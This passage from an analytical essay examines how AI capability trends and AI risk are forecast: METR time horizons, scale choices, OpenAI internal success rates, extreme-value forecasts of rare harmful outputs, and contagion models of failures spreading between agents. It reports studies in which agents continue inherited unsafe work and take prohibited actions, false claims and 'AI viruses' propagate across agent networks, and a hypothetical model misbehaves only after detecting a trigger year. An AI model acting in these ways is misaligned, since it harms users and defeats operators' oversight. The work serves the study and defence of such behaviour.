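Progress is exponential when measured in minutes and linear when measured in the logarithm of minutes. The success rate on 80-minute tasks follows an S-curve that is steepest during 2025 and almost flat by 2028. All three rows describe the same systems, and anyone with the formula for the success curve can calculate each row from the others. But someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that AI had nearly stopped improving.

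The scale of Epoch AI's index is also a choice. Its leading scores rise by about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. An evaluator could report e^C instead of each capability *C*, and e^D instead of each difficulty *D*, and rewrite the formula to match. Every predicted test score would stay the same, but the straight line would become an exponential that doubles every 15 months. No test result could show which scale is right, so the index's straight line doesn't contradict METR's exponential.

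Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two marked temperatures differ slightly in between, and nobody could say which liquid expanded evenly until thermodynamics supplied a scale that doesn't depend on any substance. A theory of how training produces ability might supply a similar scale for AI capability. Without such a theory, a forecaster who extends a straight line makes an assumption about the future by choosing the scale. Early in an epidemic, a logarithmic scale is a natural choice because each case causes new cases at a steady rate. For AI, the main reason to use one is that past results fall close to a straight line on it.

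### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps

The time horizon partly answers Lewis, because human minutes exist outside the tests. A two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task under any statistical model. But METR's success curve also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026. The simpler of their two models is:

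$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *a* is the AI system's ability, and *b* is a slope that all systems share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes *f* a straight line, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls. For METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, their fitted *f* was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

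Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except that the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. A system with a two-minute horizon then needs half a unit more ability to reach 30 minutes. Another half unit takes it only to 42 minutes.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. The gain came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed on the strongest systems, so this is no reason to discard the recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

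Their oddest finding is that the systems' abilities, once rescaled to fit, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996). Their own improved horizons match less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, with a slightly wrong label on its axis.

The label matters more for extrapolation. The function *f* may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where those tasks end. If it flattens again, a small gain in ability could raise horizons from weeks to months, and if it steepens, horizons could stall while ability keeps rising. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two are weakly related for video understanding, and a study by Mertens and others that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

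### How much the horizons depend on the analysis

In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR describes an experiment on its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It altered the data so that the system succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A death register can also contain errors, but removing a death from it can't raise the total.

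The note estimates how far other reasonable choices would move the horizons of recent systems:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, little change for most | Down for most recent systems |
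| Errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | Up by perhaps 20%, possibly 0% to 50% |

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the best systems.

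Doubling times are much more robust, as ErnestScribbler found in the November 2026 robustness check. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, it changes the date on which the trend reaches a given length by only about four months.

Measurement error leaves the doubling time unchanged only if it affects old and new systems alike. METR's correction for errors in the human completion times made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, but lowered those of the newest ones. Cutting the latest horizon by 30% while leaving the earliest unchanged removes about half a doubling from the growth between them, so the estimated doubling time gets longer. METR regards the size of this correction as very uncertain, but its direction is a reason to be careful with the fastest recent estimates.

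### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

METR rebuilt its tests for the update of 20 November 2026. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. The working-week horizon and the doubling time of about 3.6 months come from this update.

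AI systems did much worse on tasks of judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

This shows that tasks that take a person a week can differ in difficulty for an AI system. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, so a system may be able to do a week of programming even if it can't usefully do a much shorter piece of research planning. This doesn't refute the working-week horizon, which is an average over a particular set of tasks.

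Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six recent systems tasks from its own work. Hong reports that none met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capability index. A planner could not have told from the index scores alone whether the systems would meet that standard.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest attack on extrapolating horizons. He argues that evaluators favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier, and that horizons are far shorter in data from inside AI companies. He estimates a system's METR horizon from its score on Epoch AI's index and compares it with how the company's own staff fare with AI. At 80% success, the estimate for the same system is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the leading system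 on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a report on how coding agents are changing its research. Its estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

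| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures are compatible with the company's earlier announcement. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, while the percentages count only work that agents finished without help. Agents that can do some tasks of a few days may also still often fail at such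 tasks.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts. OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough test. METR's success curve has two constants, so two success rates are enough to fix it for each month. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
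| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and he is right that progress looks slow at that level. In the same data, the 50% horizon doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its trend from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% figures, because they lie far outside the bands that OpenAI measured. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that its own curve has too few constants to fit 80% horizons separately, so a system that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The online reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes METR's 80% horizons in its full title as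 "an order of magnitude off".

The gap in level is harder to explain. A horizon of two hours is only about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week, although OpenAI's staff may have used weaker systems than the one METR tested. Naam lists three criticisms he received: that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The complaint about the index is fair, because the conversion chains together two scales that both have uncertain units. Anthropic's lead could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 against the leading system and only 33 against the same system, but it can't explain the 33. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less than OpenAI.

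Impossible tasks could explain a great deal. Suppose that 15% of real jobs need a person at some point, however short the job, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or someone has to approve a change. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. If METR's curve has a slope of 1, the impossible jobs shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of four but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of jobs are impossible, a perfect agent succeeds on exactly 80% of all jobs, and any less capable agent has no 80% horizon.

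METR and OpenAI may also define human task time differently. METR times professionals who are new to a task, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time. If OpenAI bases its bands on people who know the code, its internal horizons would be shorter for an equally capable agent.

Jobs that stall for lack of a password should count in an estimate of how much research a company can hand over, because a person still has to deal with them. But an estimate of how able the system is should leave them out, since a change in office procedure could remove them overnight. Naam has good evidence that METR's horizons don't measure how much work agents can take over today, but weaker evidence that the growth METR measures is an illusion.

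### Reported cases have problems too

Epidemic counts have flaws too, so it would be unfair to compare the worst of AI evaluation with an ideal death register. Reported cases depend on who gets tested, and official counts can change when the definition of a disease changes, as the AIDS figures did after 1987. If infections rise by 10% a week and wider testing also raises the detected share by 10% a week, reported cases rise by 21% a week, and a curve fitted to them doubles in half the time the epidemic does. Deaths are easier to count, but they lag by weeks, and Streicher had to multiply Gauteng's confirmed deaths by 2.4 to allow for the missing ones.

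Nobody can count R0 directly either. The fit to Spain's first wave gave a value of about 20 because the model left out so much. An epidemic constant can therefore depend on the model as much as a time horizon does.

A flawed count of infections still estimates a true number, and a blood survey can show roughly how far off the count was. No survey could reveal an AI system's true capability, because another set of tests would only produce another score. The closest equivalent to a death count in AI is a narrower measure, such as the share of last month's research tasks that agents finished alone. People can dispute whether that share was counted properly, but they don't need a statistical model to say what it means.

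### What survives a change of scale

If one system does better than another on every kind of task, it ranks higher on any mix of tests. Often each system is better at something, and then the order depends on the mix. An ability that has stopped rising is flat on any scale, but a suitable scale can turn a gradual slowdown or acceleration into a straight line.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one does. If ability starts rising twice as fast on a particular date, the graph has a kink on that date under any smooth change of scale. The breaks that Epoch AI found in three of its four measures are therefore more informative than a gentle upward curve would be, at least for the programming and mathematics that those measures mostly cover. This holds only if the scale itself has no kink, and human time seems to have one at each end of the flat stretch from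 2 to 30 minutes.

In the *AI 2027* timeline models, a time horizon (the length of tasks an AI can complete) that grows faster than exponentially becomes infinite on a definite date. On a scale of ability, this may correspond to a finite level at which a task's length no longer matters. That doesn't make the date any more likely, but the infinity alone is not a reason to reject the model.

Of the forecasts that don't depend on capability being a quantity, the most useful name a piece of work and a success rate. For example, a forecast might say when agents will finish 80% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and OpenAI could check it by counting the tasks they finish. The forecaster still has to choose a scale for extrapolating the rate, which was 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October. A straight line through the percentages reaches 80% in December 2027. A straight line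 through the logarithm of the odds reaches it in September 2027, and one through the logarithm of the failure rate reaches it in February 2029. For October 2027 the three lines predict 73%, 83% and 61%, so if OpenAI counted again that month in the same way, the result could rule out at least one of them.

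## Curves fitted to AI risk

OpenAI can measure how often its agents finish a research task because the agents finish many such tasks. People who forecast AI risk rarely have counts like these. The failures that worry them most are rare or have never happened, so there may be no data points to fit a curve to.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose a developer tests an AI system 1,000 times and sees no dangerous response. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

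$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. For 1,000 trials the bound is about 0.3%, so the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million trials without a failure.

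The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 questions, each reworded 50 times, and all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the developer has run only 20 trials, and the bound is about 14%.

Replaying real conversations helps with the second condition. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company gave old conversations to a new model before release, counted 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and compared their rates with those after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were about ten times bigger. This method needs no fitted curve, and anyone with the later data can check its forecasts. But OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less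 than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get below that limit by extrapolating. Their method uses the chance variation in a language model's answers. A query that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to the model Llama-3.1-8B. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when asked each question once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when asked each question 10,000 times.

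Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This number can be informative even if no failure has occurred. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw evaluation queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
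3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, which gives the score that about one query in *n* will exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

In terms of probabilities, a straight line means that ln *p* shrinks towards zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example, it halves each time:

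| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | forecast |

No query in the evaluation works more than once in 10,000 attempts, yet the developer should expect one of the first 100,000 users' queries to work in 10% of attempts. This forecast depends heavily on a few data points. If the riskiest of the 1,000 evaluation queries worked only once in 100,000 attempts, the forecast would fall from 10% to about 1%.

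Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These misses are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

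In another test, the queries were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and the model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no evaluation prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, which is when a forecast is most needed. The simpler method's error in those cases was 18 points.

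These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluations, so they were small enough to test directly. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one particular sentence as a stand-in for all dangerous answers. Angell and colleagues instead estimated harmful answers directly and predicted the worst risk on unseen queries well. But their test was easy because they split 7,725 reworded questions at random into an evaluation set and a "deployment" set that was little more than twice as large and contained other versions of the same questions.

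### A shape justified by a theorem

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of *n* independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as *n* grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of *S* is nearly straight over short stretches of the tail.

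The theorem gives a reason for the curve's shape without a causal account. A forecaster doesn't need to know why a particular query gets past a model's safeguards, just as a statistician can expect the average of many independent measurements to follow a bell curve without knowing what causes each error. The theorem is a better reason to trust the shape than a good fit alone. But the curve is still descriptive, so it can't be used to predict what a new safeguard would do.

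The theorem isn't enough to support the forecast. It doesn't show that the Gumbel family is the right one. Jones and colleagues argue for that family by analogy with scaling laws, since searching through more queries resembles training for longer, but this is a guess. The theorem also describes a limit and doesn't specify how many queries are enough to get close to it.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the line can bend even when the Gumbel family is correct. For a normal distribution, for example, a line through the levels exceeded by one in 100 and one in 1,000 draws puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. The true level is 4.8, so the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, the forecast is too low.

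### When the queries or the model change

A forecast can also fail because the evaluation contains none of the queries that matter most. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, an AI agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contain many traps. An evaluation of 96 grids usually includes none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three. The agent's scores on the safe grids are little help in predicting how it will do on the dangerous ones. The draws are independent and come from one distribution, as the theorem requires, but there are too few of them to reach the part of the tail that matters.

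Their forecasts were also too low on real prompts. For all eleven language models, they underestimated the highest probability that a reply to a toxic prompt would begin with an offensive word. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times larger than the evaluation set.

A change in how people phrase their questions can make a forecast wrong. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest queries, if the deployment is large enough. A tail probability therefore depends on both the model and the source of queries.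 In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates varied substantially with the source, and warned against treating them as rates in real use.

Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries but not different kinds of queries. In practice, attackers adapt, users try new things with a more capable model, and each new model has its own tail. After any of these changes, the old and new scores come from different distributions, and the theorem no longer justifies extending the line. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its earlier scores might give no warning. Hilton argues that researchers should look inside the model for such failures, which amounts to asking for a mechanism, but the experiments so far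 have used language models with only one to four layers.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training a model to make its risk easier to forecast, which epidemiologists can't do with a disease. In two artificial settings, they trained models to keep their riskiest scores close to the fitted line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training covered only the kinds of input the researchers expected, and a model could learn to score better without becoming safer. They checked whether models did this by moving a bad answer later in the reply, and did not find it.

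### Thresholds that people choose

Kermack and McKendrick's epidemic threshold follows from their equations, and an outbreak behaves differently on either side of it. AI companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, also contain thresholds, but people set these largely by judgment, and the risk need not change sharply when a system crosses one.

Of OpenAI's two capability levels, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open unprecedented new ones. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Like the bound from 1,000 clean trials, this conclusion describes what the evidence failed to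 exclude, so a company could reach it without showing that the model has the capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a more numerical threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of this increase and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

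This last condition resembles an epidemic threshold because it concerns growth that feeds on itself. But Anthropic gives no equation that would make a doubling the critical point, and whether growth has doubled depends on the baseline. The recent growth in METR's time horizons is 1.9 times as fast as the trend from 2019 to early 2025, but only 1.2 times as fast as METR's January estimate of the trend since 2023. The policy calls for the faster baseline, though people could still disagree about when AI began to contribute significantly.

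Anthropic doesn't commit to using METR's time horizons, and writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for strong arguments instead. For automated research, such an argument has to describe at least part of a mechanism, because a trend line can't show that automation caused the doubling in speed.

### Contagion between AI agents

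The bound for clean trials and the theorem about maxima both assume independent draws. AI agents that read each other's messages may not fail independently. Suppose each failure causes *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, one original failure leads to 1/(1 − *R*) failures in all, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, failures can spread through the whole network. Testing one agent at a time would not show how failures spread between agents.

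Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested how readily agents continue unsafe work that another agent seems to have begun. Across four set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they inherited unsafe work already under way. Wu and colleagues compare this to contagion, but caution that they did not measure how often unsafe behaviour starts naturally or observe it spreading by itself through many agents.

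Compartmental equations apply literally here. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model a false claim that agents pass to one another. In a simplified version of their equations, every agent has *k* neighbours, *S* is the share of agents that have not met the claim, *E* the share that have received but not repeated it, *I* the share that are repeating it, and *C* the share that have rejected it:

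$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -mkSI + \omega C \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = mkSI - (\sigma + \nu)E$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = \nu E + \gamma I - \omega C$$

An agent in *I* sends the claim to each neighbour at rate *m* until it corrects itself, at rate γ. Agents that have received the claim adopt it at rate σ or reject it at rate ν, and ω is the rate at which agents lose a correction and become susceptible again. A few false reports can start a wider spread if:

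$$R = \frac{mk}{\gamma} \times \frac{\sigma}{\sigma + \nu} > 1$$

The first factor is the number of exposures one agent causes before it corrects itself, and the second is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. Whoever runs the agents could estimate both from message logs, which is more than a health agency can do for most diseases.

In one example, each of 32 agents causes 0.12 exposures to a claim per neighbour, and a third of exposures lead to adoption. With *k* neighbours, *R* is then 0.04*k*, which reaches 1 at 25 neighbours. But agents also benefit from comparing answers. If each is right 65% of the time and they decide by majority vote, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. Having 16 to 24 neighbours therefore achieves this accuracy while keeping *R* below 1. In simulations, the claim reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours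 and 19.6% with 30, so the threshold isn't sharp in a network this small. The result assumes that an agent with more neighbours sends more messages. If it instead divides a fixed number of messages among them, *k* cancels out and extra links don't raise *R*.

Niu and colleagues then ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. When the agent that started the claim had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of them accepted it, which is one third each time. This is weaker support than it looks, because the design fixed the share at one third. The experimenters told each agent how reliable its sources were, and the agents followed those figures in all 420 decisions. Even when an average of 1.67 neighbours accepted the claim, it stopped spreading after one round because every agent had already seen it.

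Spread in real networks may also be much less even than the equations assume. In experiments that traced which agent infected which, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 43% of the agents infected in the first 30 time steps passed nothing on, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the spread. An average *R* hides this difference. The difference matters for control because screening the output of the most widely read agents could prevent a disproportionate share of infections. The median delay between one infection and the next was ten time steps for every model, mostly because of the schedule of agents' turns.

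Recovery is harder to estimate, because it depends on how quickly people notice and repair affected agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses equations in which repaired agents can catch the infection again, and assumes a repair rate. For the most resistant model tested, about 95% of agents end up infected if operators repair 5% of infected agents in each cycle. The same formula gives about 37% if they repair half. The infection rate came from tests, but the forecast depends at least as much on the repair rate, which nobody has measured.

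*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other conditions for a threshold of this kind. Infected agents must act independently, conditions must stay roughly steady, and there must be plenty of susceptible agents. Real groups of agents often share systems and login details, and their connections change while defenders respond. An operator can also replace the model behind every agent overnight, which changes all their adoption and correction rates. A curve fitted to the old agents' failures would then be of little use. But the operator could test a harmless false claim on a few isolated agents running the new model, measure their rates, and use the equations to recalculate *R* before making the switch.
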